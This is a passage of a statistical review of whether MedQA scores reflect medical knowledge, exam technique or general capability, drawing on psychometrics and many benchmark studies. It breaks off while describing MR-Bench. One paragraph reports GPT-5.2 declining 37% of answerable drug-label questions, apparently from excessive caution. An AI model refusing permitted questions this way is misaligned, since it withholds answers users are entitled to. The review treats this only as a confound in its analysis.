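A set of models might have a standard deviation of 12 points on MedQA and a correlation of 0.77 between MedQA and a second test. Keeping only strong models, with a standard deviation of 3 points, lowers the correlation to 0.29. Adding very weak models until the standard deviation reaches 24 points raises the correlation to 0.92. The relation between the tests is the same in all three cases.

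This matters more now that the leading models all score above 90% on MedQA. A study of current leading models could find a weak correlation where an older study with a wide mix of models found a strong one, even if nothing else had changed. Researchers could guard against this by reporting the slope of the line, which this kind of selection does not change. Near the ceiling, though, a straight line may not fit the data, because a model that answers 97% of the questions correctly has little room to improve its score.

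Noise in the scores lowers correlations too. If we call the share of a score's variation that isn't noise its reliability, then

> observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Chance could account for as much as 24% of the variation in the English Glianorex scores, which would make their reliability 0.76. The MedQA test set has 1,273 questions and its scores vary much more between models, so its reliability is probably about 0.99. Correcting for both reliabilities would raise the correlation from 0.77 to 0.89. This is an upper estimate because all the models answered the same questions, so chance affected their scores partly in the same way.

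Both problems get worse as scores approach 100%. Among models that average 95% on MedQA with a standard deviation of one point, chance could account for more than a third of the variation in their scores. A low correlation in such a group would be weak evidence that the two tests measure different things.

### Differences between models and processes inside one

Even a precise correlation, after controlling for general capability, would describe a group of models, while the dispute is largely about what happens inside a model when it answers a question. Psychologists have found that conclusions about groups often don't hold for individuals. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, give the example of typing. Across people, faster typists make fewer mistakes, because good typists are both quick and accurate, but any one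 person makes more mistakes when forced to type faster than usual.

Similarly, language models that write longer explanations might score higher because stronger models do both. Making a particular model write more could still leave its score unchanged or lower it.

Borsboom and colleagues use Einstein as an example. A study of differences in IQ scores might support the claim that Einstein would outscore a man called John because he is more intelligent, but it would not show that intelligence, as the study defines it, affected Einstein's thinking while he worked on a question. They point out that a statistical model can fit a population without fitting most of its members. Similarly, the scores of several language models could lie close to one line even if one model recalled MedQA items, another used exam technique and a third worked through the cases.

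Molenaar and Campbell (2009), in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, argue that results about groups apply to individuals only under strict conditions, which psychological processes rarely meet. Borsboom and Haslbeck explain two of these conditions: each individual's behaviour must be stable over time, and the same process must produce everyone's behaviour. A language model with fixed parameters meets the first condition better than any person does. It is much more doubtful that different models share the same process, since they differ in size, training data and later tuning.

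The philosopher Naftali Weinberger has objected that a hidden variable can't cause differences between individuals unless it also acts as a cause within them. Borsboom, in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits him with making clear how strong the assumptions behind hidden-variable models are. If Weinberger is right and exam technique causes the differences in MedQA scores, then at least some language models must be using it. But the regression doesn't establish that exam technique is the cause, so it can't show that any of them use it.

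The correlation does rule out some theories. Borsboom and Haslbeck note that much of the evidence that smoking causes cancer came from comparing people, and argue that patterns in group data narrow the range of acceptable theories. Any theory of MedQA scores has to explain why models that score well on it also tend to do better on questions about an invented organ. This would be hard to explain if the scores depended only on stored medical facts and a model's store of those facts were unrelated to its other abilities.

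Language models also allow an experiment that is impossible with people. To learn how one person's chance of a right answer varies, a psychologist would have to ask the same question many times and erase the person's memory in between. Borsboom and colleagues therefore regard the link between groups and individuals as untestable. With a language model, a researcher can repeat the question in a new session each time, and can change one feature of the question while keeping the rest.

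### Positive correlations without a common cause

So far, general capability has appeared as a single thing that some models have more of. That idea comes from research on human intelligence, where scores on all kinds of mental tests correlate positively. Spearman's *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) laid the groundwork for explaining these correlations with one general factor, later called *g*. He and his followers looked for an ordering of the tests in which the correlations shrank steadily from one corner of the correlation table to the other, with a constant ratio between any two columns. They took this pattern as proof of a general factor.

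Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced nearly the same pattern with dice. He let a pupil's score on each imaginary test be the total of a set of dice, some of which also counted towards other tests. The correlation between two tests is then the number of dice they share, divided by the square root of the product of their sizes, so tests with 20 and 21 dice that have five in common correlate at 5/√420, or 0.24. Thomson distributed 145 dice over ten tests so that no die counted towards more than five of them. He and his students threw them all 36 times, to imitate a class of 36 boys, and the resulting correlations passed Spearman's test for a general factor. By his calculation, it would take more than a thousand pupils to begin to tell his table of correlations from one with a real general factor.

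The same can happen with medical benchmarks. Suppose performance on each of three tests depends equally on two of three independent skills:

| Test | Medical knowledge | Exam technique | Drawing inferences from a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Glianorex test | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diagnosis from hospital notes | Yes | No | Yes |

Each pair of tests shares one skill, so every correlation is 0.5, although no skill helps on all three tests. MedQA correlates with the Glianorex test because exam technique helps on both, and with diagnosis because medical knowledge helps on both. In this case, the pattern argument and the medical argument are each half right, and the correlations that support them are identical.

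Thomson was careful to conclude from his dice only that the correlations could not settle whether general ability exists. Psychologists later raised other objections to his theory. For instance, some tests that seem to have nothing in common correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, which should draw on many of the same skills, correlate only modestly. But *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) compares a modern version of Thomson's theory with Spearman's and finds that the two are still statistically indistinguishable, though they imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

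In a third explanation, skills become correlated because they help one another grow. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, compare the mind to a lake. If lakes with cleaner water also had more fish and a greater variety of plants, a statistician could extract a general factor of lake quality, even though the parts of each lake merely supported one another. In their model, each skill *x* grows at a rate *a* towards a limit *K*, and other skills add to its growth with a strength *M*:

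> growth of *x*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ, where the sum runs over all the other skills

If two skills help each other equally, their growth stops when *x*₁ = *K*₁ + *M* × *x*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *M* × *x*₁. If the limits *K*₁ and *K*₂ are unrelated and vary equally from person to person, the correlation between the skills is then 2*M*/(1 + *M*²). For *M* = 0.3, the correlation is 0.55, even though the skills have no common cause.

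van der Maas and colleagues had children's development in mind, but a language model that reads better might also learn more medicine from a textbook, and medical knowledge might in turn help it to follow difficult texts. For the dispute about MedQA, this means that controlling for "general capability" may not remove a single outside cause. It may remove some of the medical knowledge along with the skills that helped the model to acquire it.

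### Crossing subject with format

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, by Campbell and Fiske (1959), offers a more useful way to arrange such correlations. Every test combines a trait, their term for what it is meant to measure, with a method of measuring it. To separate the two, researchers need at least two traits and two methods, and should test every combination.

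For MedQA, the traits could be medicine and law, and the methods could be multiple-choice questions and free-form answers. The correlations below are invented. The figures in brackets are correlations between two different tests of the same subject in the same format.

| | Medicine, multiple choice | Law, multiple choice | Medicine, free answer | Law, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
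| Law, multiple choice | 0.80 | (0.90) | | |
| Medicine, free answer | 0.55 | 0.45 | (0.90) | |
| Law, free answer | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.80 | (0.90) |

The table is based on the assumption that 45% of the variation in each score comes from general capability, 35% from the format, 10% from the subject and 10% from chance. The correlation between two tests is the sum of the shares they have in common. MedQA and a multiple-choice law exam share general capability and format, so their correlation is 0.80, while MedQA and a free-answer medical test share general capability and subject, so their correlation is 0.55.

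If the two shares are swapped, so that subject accounts for 35% and format for 10%, the correlation with the law exam falls to 0.55 and the one with the free-answer medical test rises to 0.80. But two multiple-choice medical exams still correlate at 0.90. The medical argument most naturally compares MedQA with another exam like it, and that correlation is the same whether format or subject matters more.

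Campbell and Fiske would count that comparison as closer to a check of reliability than of validity. In their terms, reliability is agreement between very similar ways of measuring the same trait, and validity is agreement between very different ways. They set four requirements for a valid set of tests:

- Tests of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero.
- They should correlate more than tests that share neither trait nor method.
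- They should correlate more than tests that share only a method.
- The traits should show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods are used.

The invented table meets the first two requirements, since 0.55 is well above zero and higher than 0.45. It fails the third, because 0.55 is lower than 0.80. Two subjects are too few to check the fourth properly.

Campbell and Fiske found that real tests often failed because they correlated too highly with measures of something they should differ from. In one study of rats, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when the researcher measured both with an activity wheel, about as high as the reliability of each measure. Hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in a different apparatus. Campbell and Fiske also describe a test of social intelligence whose parts correlated with one another at between 0.23 and 0.31,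 and often more strongly with parts of a test of general mental alertness.

The regression on the Glianorex test fills one cell of such a table, for tests with the same format and mostly different content. A correlation of 0.77 there would be worrying if MedQA correlated at only 0.5 with free-answer medicine, but much less so if it correlated at 0.9. A free-answer version of the Glianorex test would not fill the gap well. Models can't name invented hormones they have never heard of, so nearly all would score close to zero on the factual questions, and the narrow range of scores would hide any relation. Free-answer tests in law or engineering would work better, because models can know something about those subjects.

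Alaa and colleagues expect a valid MedQA to predict how models rank at diagnosing real patients, but not necessarily at summarizing medical texts or planning treatment. That standard is hard to apply because a model with more general capability will usually be better at all three. The same difficulty appears in the invented table, where tests that share neither subject nor format still correlate at 0.45. Campbell and Fiske thought that researchers could often hope only for relative validity, meaning that two tests of a trait agree more than their shared methods would explain. MedQA would have relative validity if it predicted diagnosis better than an equally reliable law exam did.

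On free-answer tests, grading is also part of the method. If one language model grades both the medical and the legal answers and gives higher scores to confident prose, that could raise the correlation between the two tests. Using different graders for different tests would reduce this effect. Marsh and colleagues (2026) extend Campbell and Fiske's approach with latent correlations, which estimate how the underlying abilities are related after allowing for noise in the scores. That would help to compare a long test such as MedQA with a short set of hand-graded cases.

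### Changing one model at a time

A table of this kind still compares models that differ in many ways at once. Borsboom and colleagues accept that height can have effects within a person because we know how to change it. Einstein, for example, could reach a higher shelf in platform shoes. We can similarly change a single language model by training it further, while its size, design and earlier training stay the same.

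Griot's comparison of Internist.ai with Mistral 7B was an experiment of this type, but Internist.ai was trained on textbooks and exam questions together. A more precise experiment would train several copies of one base model on different material and test each on MedQA, the Glianorex questions and free-answer medical questions. A copy trained on the same amount of general text would serve as the baseline.

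| Extra training | If MedQA mainly rewards medical knowledge | If MedQA mainly rewards exam technique |
|---|---|---|
| Medical textbooks without any questions | MedQA and free-answer medicine both rise | Free-answer medicine rises, MedQA barely changes |
| Multiple-choice law exams | MedQA barely changes | MedQA and the Glianorex test both rise |

The two readings lead to different predictions here, but to the same predictions about correlations. If the textbook copy gained ten points on MedQA and the law copy gained one, that would be strong evidence against the pattern reading, however strongly MedQA correlated with the Glianorex test across models.

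The experiment has some difficulties. A copy trained only on textbooks might know more medicine but be unable to use it in an answer, so every copy would need the same short practice at answering questions on an unrelated subject. The wording of the prompt also matters. Griot and colleagues cite research in which the apparent gains from medical training disappeared once the researchers had found the best prompt for each model. Law exams teach exam tricks, but they also give practice in reading a long case and picking out the relevant facts. If training on them raised MedQA scores, a further copy trained on legal cases with free-form answers could show how much of the gain came from practice with multiple-choice options.

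Detecting small effects would also require many questions. For a model that gets about 60% right, the difference between two copies' scores on 488 questions has a standard error of about three points if their errors are independent. Reducing that to one point would require about 4,800 questions, or somewhat fewer if the copies tend to miss the same ones. The experiment would also need several training runs for each kind of material, because two runs on the same data can end with different scores.

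The best models are poor subjects for this experiment. Their training data probably already includes most medical textbooks and many exam questions, and with scores above 90% they have little room to improve. A smaller model trained from the start on text without medical exams would give clearer results, though larger models might not learn in the same way.

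## Correlations across many models and many tests

Most of the published evidence compares existing models, and some of it covers far more than the fourteen in the Glianorex regression. The larger studies also include arithmetic and programming tests, so they can show whether MedQA scores correlate more strongly with scores on other medical tests than with scores on non-medical ones.

### MedQA, other benchmarks and clinical tasks

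Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, looked for papers from January 2023 to January 2025 that tested at least three language models on a clinical task. They began with 19,322 search results and ended with 168 papers, which gave them 702 scores for 85 models on 195 tasks. They then collected scores on nine medical and six general benchmarks from papers and developers' reports.

MedQA had an average rank correlation (ρ) of 0.81 with the other medical benchmarks and 0.87 with the general ones. With the clinical tasks, the figure was 0.59. Kim and Yoon conclude that MedQA is the best of these benchmarks at predicting clinical performance, but that it predicts it only moderately well. The separate correlations tell us more than the averages:

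| Test | What it contains | ρ with MedQA | ρ with clinical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Licensing exam questions | – | 0.59 |
| MedMCQA | Medical entrance exam questions | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | Medical exam questions | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| MMLU anatomy | Anatomy exam questions | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| PubMedQA | Questions about research abstracts | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| MMLU, all subjects | General exam questions | 0.91 | 0.52 |
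| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| HumanEval | Short programs to write | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.84 | 0.42 |

PubMedQA and anatomy lower MedQA's average correlation with other medical tests. Without those two, its average correlation with the remaining six is 0.88. Its average correlation with the six general tests, calculated from the individual correlations, is also 0.88. So MedQA ranks models about as similarly to tests of programming and arithmetic as to most other medical exams.

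Neither reading of MedQA explains why GSM8K and HumanEval scores track MedQA scores so closely. Medical knowledge and exam technique can't be the reason, because the two tests contain no medicine and aren't multiple choice. The obvious explanation is general capability. The figures also give a rough estimate of how closely MedQA follows general capability, which the Glianorex regression lacked, though the estimate comes from a different set of models. We still don't know how closely the Glianorex test follows general capability.

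Scores on school arithmetic predict clinical performance almost as well as MedQA scores do (ρ = 0.54 and 0.59, respectively).

Kim and Yoon write that BBH and MMLU correlate most strongly with medical benchmarks, and infer that medical questions depend more on logical reasoning and broad knowledge than on mathematics. But two column headings in the table behind this claim seem to be swapped. The separate correlations average 0.73 for BBH and 0.72 for MMLU, lower than for GSM8K and HumanEval (both 0.76) or MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (0.77). Only MATH, at 0.63, fits their inference.

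### What the clinical tasks were

The correlation between MedQA and clinical performance varied a lot with the kind of task and the source of the questions:

| Group of tasks | ρ with MedQA | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **By type** | | |
| Treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients | 0.52 | 7 |
| Overall management | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from text | 0.28 | 13 |
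| **By source** | | |
| Specialist board exams | 0.76 | 19 |
| Quizzes | 0.66 | 20 |
| Patients' common questions | 0.58 | 8 |
| Clinical vignettes | 0.54 | 34 |
| Other | 0.36 | 13 |

Multiple-choice questions account for 66% of the scores, and board exams and quizzes for 39%, although Kim and Yoon describe these evaluations as taking place in "real-world clinical settings". Even the vignettes include simulated patients written by language models. The overall correlation of 0.59 is therefore partly between one exam and others. The correlation for board exams alone, 0.76, is weak evidence of how models would do with patients.

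The correlation was 0.60 on multiple-choice tasks and 0.55 on tasks without answer options, where experts rated the models' answers. If the shared multiple-choice format were the main reason for the correlation, the drop should have been much larger. This is some evidence that MedQA measures more than exam technique, but only 25 tasks used expert ratings, and general capability would help with both kinds of task.

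Many of the differences between groups are also uncertain. When a task compares four models and there is no real relation, ρ has a standard deviation of 0.58, so even an average over seven tasks has a standard error of about 0.2. The gap between diagnosis and answering patients could easily be due to chance. The gap between diagnosis and extracting information is about twice its standard error, so it's more likely to be real. It's also plausible, because finding a drug dose in a long note requires little of the knowledge that MedQA tests.

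### How large is the gap?

Kim and Yoon compare MedQA's clinical correlation of 0.588 with correlations of 0.675 to 0.787 between benchmarks. The two ends of that range are on different scales. The upper one is an average of Spearman's ρ, while the lower one is an average of Kendall's τ, which takes every pair of models and subtracts the share that the two tests put in opposite orders from the share they put in the same order. Kendall's τ is usually the smaller of the two. Keeping them apart gives a fairer comparison:

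| MedQA with | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Other medical benchmarks | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| General benchmarks | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Clinical tasks | 0.59 | 0.52 |

The gap between medical benchmarks and clinical tasks is 0.22 on Spearman's scale but only 0.14 on Kendall's. Part of the reason is the small number of models in each clinical task, 3.6 on average. In small samples, ρ tends to come out too low when the true relation is positive. If *n* is the number of models, its expected value is

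> expected ρ = (3 × true τ + (*n* − 2) × true ρ) / (*n* + 1)

Suppose a clinical task correlated with MedQA as strongly as the other medical benchmarks do, with a true ρ of 0.81 and a true τ of 0.66. With four models, the expected ρ would be (3 × 0.66 + 2 × 0.81)/5, or 0.72. Small samples alone could explain about 0.09 of the 0.22 gap in ρ. Kendall's τ doesn't have this bias, so its gap of 0.14 is the better estimate.

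Noise in the clinical scores probably explains some of the remaining gap. Kim and Yoon accepted studies with as few as 20 cases. If two models would get 68% and 73% right in the long run, a study with 50 cases will put them in the wrong order almost 30% of the time, assuming independent errors. Many papers also didn't specify which version of a commercial model was tested, so Kim and Yoon assumed it was the latest one available some months before submission or publication. Where they guessed wrong, they paired a clinical score with a different version's MedQA score.

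About 42% of the medical benchmark scores were unavailable, and Kim and Yoon filled the gaps with predictions from the scores they had. They had MedQA scores for 129 of 138 models, and leaving out all the predicted scores changes MedQA's clinical correlation only from 0.588 to 0.603. But without the predicted scores, MedQA drops from first place to third, just behind two MMLU subjects, and MMLU-Pro's correlation falls from 0.40 to 0.17. The claim that MedQA is the best predictor therefore depends on how one treats the missing data.

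Kim and Yoon also combined all the clinical results into one estimate per model, adjusting for the kind of task. Several versions of GPT-4 ranked above the average doctor. But the small Llama-3.1-8B ranked above the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that the clinical estimates are still very noisy.

### Giving more weight to informative questions

A percentage score counts every question equally, although some questions separate strong models from weak ones much better than others. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, tried to improve on this with item response theory, which large exam boards use to put candidates on a common scale. It estimates an ability θ for each model and two numbers for each question, its difficulty *b* and its discrimination *a*:

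> probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, its chance is 73% when the question's discrimination, *a*, is 1 and 88% when *a* is 2. A right answer to a question with a high *a* is therefore stronger evidence of ability.

Luo and colleagues gave 71 models 100 questions on each of 11 medical topics, drawn from MedQA, MedMCQA and the harder MedXpertQA. They then used factor analysis to drop questions that didn't fit a single ability within their topic, which left 645 of the 1,100. On models and questions it had not been fitted to, the method correctly predicted 83% of the outcomes.

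They compared the resulting ranking, and one based on plain accuracy, with other rankings of the same models. All the figures are Kendall's τ:

| Compared with | Models | Plain accuracy | Item response ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 71 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| MedXpertQA | 71 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Public votes on medical answers | 36 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Experts' votes on medical answers | 21 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
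| Open-ended clinical questions | 12 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Summaries of clinical notes | 14 | −0.30 | −0.28 |

The correlations in the first two rows are high partly because MedQA and MedXpertQA supplied some of the questions. The votes are more independent evidence, because they come from LMArena, where people choose between two models' answers. If scores were normally distributed, a τ of 0.57 would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.78. So scores on multiple-choice medical questions predict which models people prefer on medical topics, but people may also prefer models that write more clearly or confidently.

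Luo and colleagues argue that their ranking captures medical reasoning rather than general language ability, because it agrees with rankings on clinical questions and not with rankings on summaries. The evidence is weak. With 14 models, the negative correlation for summaries could easily be due to chance. The ranking also agrees less with experts' votes than with the public's, and if it captured medical reasoning, we would expect the reverse. The improvement over plain accuracy is also small, and none of the individual differences is statistically significant.

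Two features of the method may also hide what is specific to medicine. It dropped questions that don't follow the main ability in a topic, which could remove those that depend on unusual medical knowledge. It also counted any reply other than a single letter as a failure, so scores at the bottom of the ranking may partly reflect trouble following instructions. CodeLlama 7B, a small programming model, scored 14.8%.

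### When researchers want a low correlation

A high correlation with an established test is often presented as proof that a new benchmark works, but a low one can also be presented as proof that the benchmark measures something new. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 17,223 questions about the official labels of prescription drugs. Across ten models, scores on the questions that require combining two sections of a label had a correlation of −0.41 with MedQA scores, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that the two tests "tap distinct capabilities".

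Xiong and colleagues may be right, since MedQA rewards remembered knowledge and their test supplies the text. But the 95% interval for a correlation of −0.41 across ten models runs from −0.82 to 0.30, and they say that only correlations beyond about 0.63 would be significant. Excessive caution could also explain the strong models' poor scores more simply, without any lack of reading ability. GPT-5.2 declined to answer 37% of the two-section questions that had an answer, compared with 18% for the small Llama-8B.

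Small samples can also produce high correlations. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.946 between MedQA and 100 published clinical cases, and 0.995 for another benchmark, and treats the difference as meaningful, although each figure comes from only three models. If two tests were unrelated and their scores were normally distributed, a sample of three models would still show a correlation of 0.946 or more about one time in ten.

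A newer collection of tests, *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), shows how much a correlation can depend on a single model. It tested 61 models on 19 benchmarks with checkable answers, many of them multiple-choice, and a smaller group of models on open-ended tasks graded by other language models. It doesn't report a correlation between the two kinds of test, but it gives average win rates on both for ten models. The rank correlation between the two sets of win rates is only 0.24.

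The correlation is weak mostly because of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which ranked first of the ten models on checkable answers and eighth on open-ended tasks. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.50. Warner and colleagues also chose mainly strong models for the open-ended tasks, and a narrow range of ability lowers correlations. Their results are still useful to anyone choosing among the best models, because they show that the model with the highest exam scores may not give the best written answers.

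### One factor behind most benchmark scores

Several studies have looked for a general factor in language models' test scores, as Spearman did with people's. Factor analysis splits the variation in each test's scores into a part shared with other tests and a part specific to that test. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found that one factor accounted for 66% of the variation in 591 models' scores on 12 tests. They give 40 to 50% as the usual figure for people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 tests.

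Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even higher figure, 90%, for 19 models on five tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that captures as much variation as possible. This method gives higher percentages when there are few tests. If all pairs of *K* tests have the same correlation *r*, the first component takes

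> share = (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*

The share would be 20% even if the five tests were unrelated. Krakauer's 90% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88, so it is closer to the other results than it looks.

Newer models also tend to do better on all the tests, which raises all the correlations. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the share fell to 77%, equivalent to an average correlation of 0.71. Progress over time therefore doesn't fully explain the general factor, but the factor may still largely reflect model size. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such analyses is mostly a proxy for size.

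Kearns makes the same criticism of a method by Ruan and colleagues, who compress many benchmark scores into a few "capabilities" and use these to predict scores on new tasks. In his own statistical model, a language model's size influences several capabilities, which then influence its scores, and the model allows for some error. Kearns reports that this predicts performance on unseen tests better than their method does. So general capability could be several abilities that grow together as models get bigger, which would fit Thomson's dice as well as Spearman's *g*.

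Models' scores on the usual tests are so closely correlated that they show little about separate skills. *BenchScope* (2026) estimates that the six scores on a popular public leaderboard amount to about 1.7 independent measurements. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, have a rank correlation of 0.96. Ilić and Gignac accept that similarity among their tests may have inflated the general factor they found. A set of tests that also covered spatial problems or long conversations might produce a weaker one.

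After removing the first component, Krakauer found that most pairs of tests were negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence of specialised skills hidden under the general one, but the average gives almost no information about specialisation. His first component weights the five tests nearly equally, so each model's remaining scores must add up to almost zero, and five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative: competition mathematics with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

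The general factor may also be weakening. Across four tests, Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are too few to establish a trend, as he acknowledges. If the decline continued, a model's general strength would predict its medical ability less well than it used to.

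### What is left for medicine

None of these general-factor results measures how much of a medical score is specifically medical. We can estimate this roughly by applying the partial correlation formula to Kim and Yoon's rank correlations. MedQA and MedMCQA correlate at 0.95, and MMLU correlates at 0.91 with MedQA and 0.88 with MedMCQA. Controlling for MMLU leaves a correlation of 0.75 between the two medical tests.

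Controlling for MMLU should remove some exam technique and medical knowledge, but it evidently doesn't remove all of general capability. The partial correlation between MedQA and GSM8K is still 0.51, although one tests medicine and the other school arithmetic. The difference between this and the 0.75 for the two medical tests is a better sign than 0.75 alone of what the medical tests have in common beyond general capability.

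That extra part may not all be medical knowledge. Some of Kim and Yoon's models had medical fine-tuning, and training on exam questions may have raised their scores on both tests. Researchers who report a model's MedQA and MedMCQA scores also often use the same prompts for both, which would make the scores more alike. The partial correlations are only approximate, because each correlation uses a different subset of models.

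Less correlation remains for clinical tasks. Controlling for GSM8K reduces MedQA's correlation with them from 0.59 to about 0.28, and controlling for MedQA reduces GSM8K's from 0.54 to about 0.02. MedQA scores therefore seem to contain some information about clinical performance that GSM8K scores lack, while GSM8K adds almost nothing to MedQA. This is modest evidence that MedQA measures something specifically medical, but many of the clinical tasks are multiple-choice, so exam technique could account for some of the 0.28.

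Models that do well in one medical specialty also tend to do well in others. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compares models' scores across 38 specialties and finds correlations above 0.9 among cardiology, infectious disease, haematology and lung medicine. Correlations are lower for pathology and radiation oncology, which the paper attributes to the specialised knowledge they require. Noise would also lower the correlations for specialties with few questions, so the number of cases in each would need checking before accepting that explanation.

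Further training of a single model gives clearer evidence that medical performance can change separately from general capability. Warner and colleagues compared Baichuan M3, a medically fine-tuned model, with Qwen3 235B, the general model it was built on. On tests with checkable answers, which were mostly exam-style, their win rates were almost equal, at 0.598 for Baichuan and 0.603 for Qwen. On open-ended medical tasks, Baichuan led by 0.568 to 0.516, so its medical training had improved something that the first set of tests did not detect.

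Other fine-tuned models did improve on the checkable tests. Google's MedGemma 27B had a win rate of 0.502, compared with 0.461 for its base model. Kim and Yoon had found no substantial clinical advantage for medically fine-tuned models, but they tested older models and compared them with general models of similar size, not with the base models they were fine-tuned from.

In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), medical training raised the scores of Google's Gemma-4-31B on the hard part of HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded against written criteria, by 8 to 25 points depending on the theme. Its scores on six general benchmarks rose or fell by about three points or less. Training can therefore produce large medical gains within one model even when a general factor accounts for most of the differences between models.

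Those gains were uneven. Scores rose most for expressing uncertainty (about 25 points) and asking for missing information (about 24). Tasks involving health data improved by 13 points, and complex responses by 8. A model can learn to express doubt and ask questions because the grading criteria reward it, without learning much more medicine. These habits could still help with real patients, who often leave out important facts that an exam question would include.

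## Exam scores set against real patient cases

Many of the clinical tasks behind Kim and Yoon's correlation of 0.59 were themselves exam questions. Hospital records allow a more direct test because they show what was wrong with real patients and what their doctors did about it.

### Matching exam questions to hospital notes

Alaa and colleagues tested whether a model that answers a MedQA question correctly can use the same knowledge on patients. They classified the right answer to each question as a drug or a diagnosis and found its standard hospital code. They then searched the records of a large academic medical centre for progress notes that named the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan", where doctors write what they think is wrong and what they intend to do. They collected ten notes per question and tested models on the decisions in them, without the answer options that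 MedQA provides.

Their main measure, α, is the probability that a model gets a patient's case right, given that it answered the matching question correctly. If MedQA predicted clinical performance perfectly, they would expect α to approach 100%.

| Model | MedQA (%) | Patient cases (%) | α: cases whose question the model got right (%) | Cases whose question it got wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
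| Llama 3 | 54 | 48 | 56 | 39 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| Chimera Llama | 60 | 45 | 48 | 41 |
| Biomerge | 57 | 36 | 49 | 19 |
| Orpomed | 49 | 24 | 38 | 11 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61 | 37 | 49 | 18 |
| PMY MedLlama | 75 | 36 | 45 | 9 |

Alaa and colleagues don't report the last column, but it can be calculated from the others if the MedQA scores are for the matched questions. Rounding could shift its figures by a few points.

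Across the seven models, the correlation between MedQA accuracy and accuracy on patient cases is about −0.06. GPT-4 lowers it because it often gave no answer to the hospital notes, and without GPT-4 the correlation is about 0.18. Seven models are too few to establish even the "modest" relation that Alaa and colleagues describe. The 95% interval runs from −0.78 to 0.73 with all seven and from −0.74 to 0.87 without GPT-4, so the study is compatible with both Kim and Yoon's 0.59 and no relation. GPT-4's MedQA score is also 15 points below the 86.1% that Liévin and colleagues list, so the prompts or the scoring may have put it at a disadvantage.

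The results for α are more informative because they compare a model's performance on one question with its performance on related patients. α is 1 to 14 points higher than overall accuracy on patient cases. Alaa and colleagues consider this a small improvement and conclude that a right answer on the benchmark doesn't strongly predict a right decision in practice.

That comparison understates the link, because the overall figure already includes the cases that α covers. PMY MedLlama got 75% of the questions right, so three quarters of its patient cases count towards both figures. Comparing the last two columns of the table is fairer. The gap between them ranges from 3 points for GPT-4 to 36 for PMY MedLlama, and is at least 17 for five of the seven models. For most of these models, a right answer on a question is a fairly good sign that the model will do better with related patients. Common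 diseases could account for some of the gap, since a model trained on a lot of text about heart failure will tend to get both the question and the related patient cases right.

Even so, α never exceeds 56%. Real notes are harder than exam questions. Alaa and colleagues found that they contain many more medical concepts than MedQA vignettes do, and many details in a patient's record are irrelevant to the decision. The lack of answer options also matters, since every model's MedQA accuracy fell when the researchers added more choices. Lower scores on a harder task don't necessarily mean that the easier test is a bad predictor.

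The matching was also crude. A doctor may list a drug in the plan because the patient has taken it for years. Hospital patients often have several diagnoses, so a model could name a correct one that isn't the one in the question. A patient recovering from surgery for a dissection has the same code as the exam question about diagnosing one, but the clinical problem is different. Alaa and colleagues accept that shared answers may be a poor measure of clinical similarity and present the study as a proof of concept. Bad matches would tend to lower α and narrow the gap between the last two columns, so a study with better matches might find a stronger link.

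### Medical training that helps on the exam but not on the records

Ren and colleagues built a larger test, MR-Bench, from 1,000 hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised patient records. They sampled 250 admissions from each of four periods to cover changes in medical practice. The model receives the patient's diagnoses, medical history, allergies and medicines on arrival. It must then fill a gap in the list of prescriptions or choose the procedures for that admission. Each task has eight options, and more than one can be correct. Some of the wrong drugs interact dangerously with the right ones.

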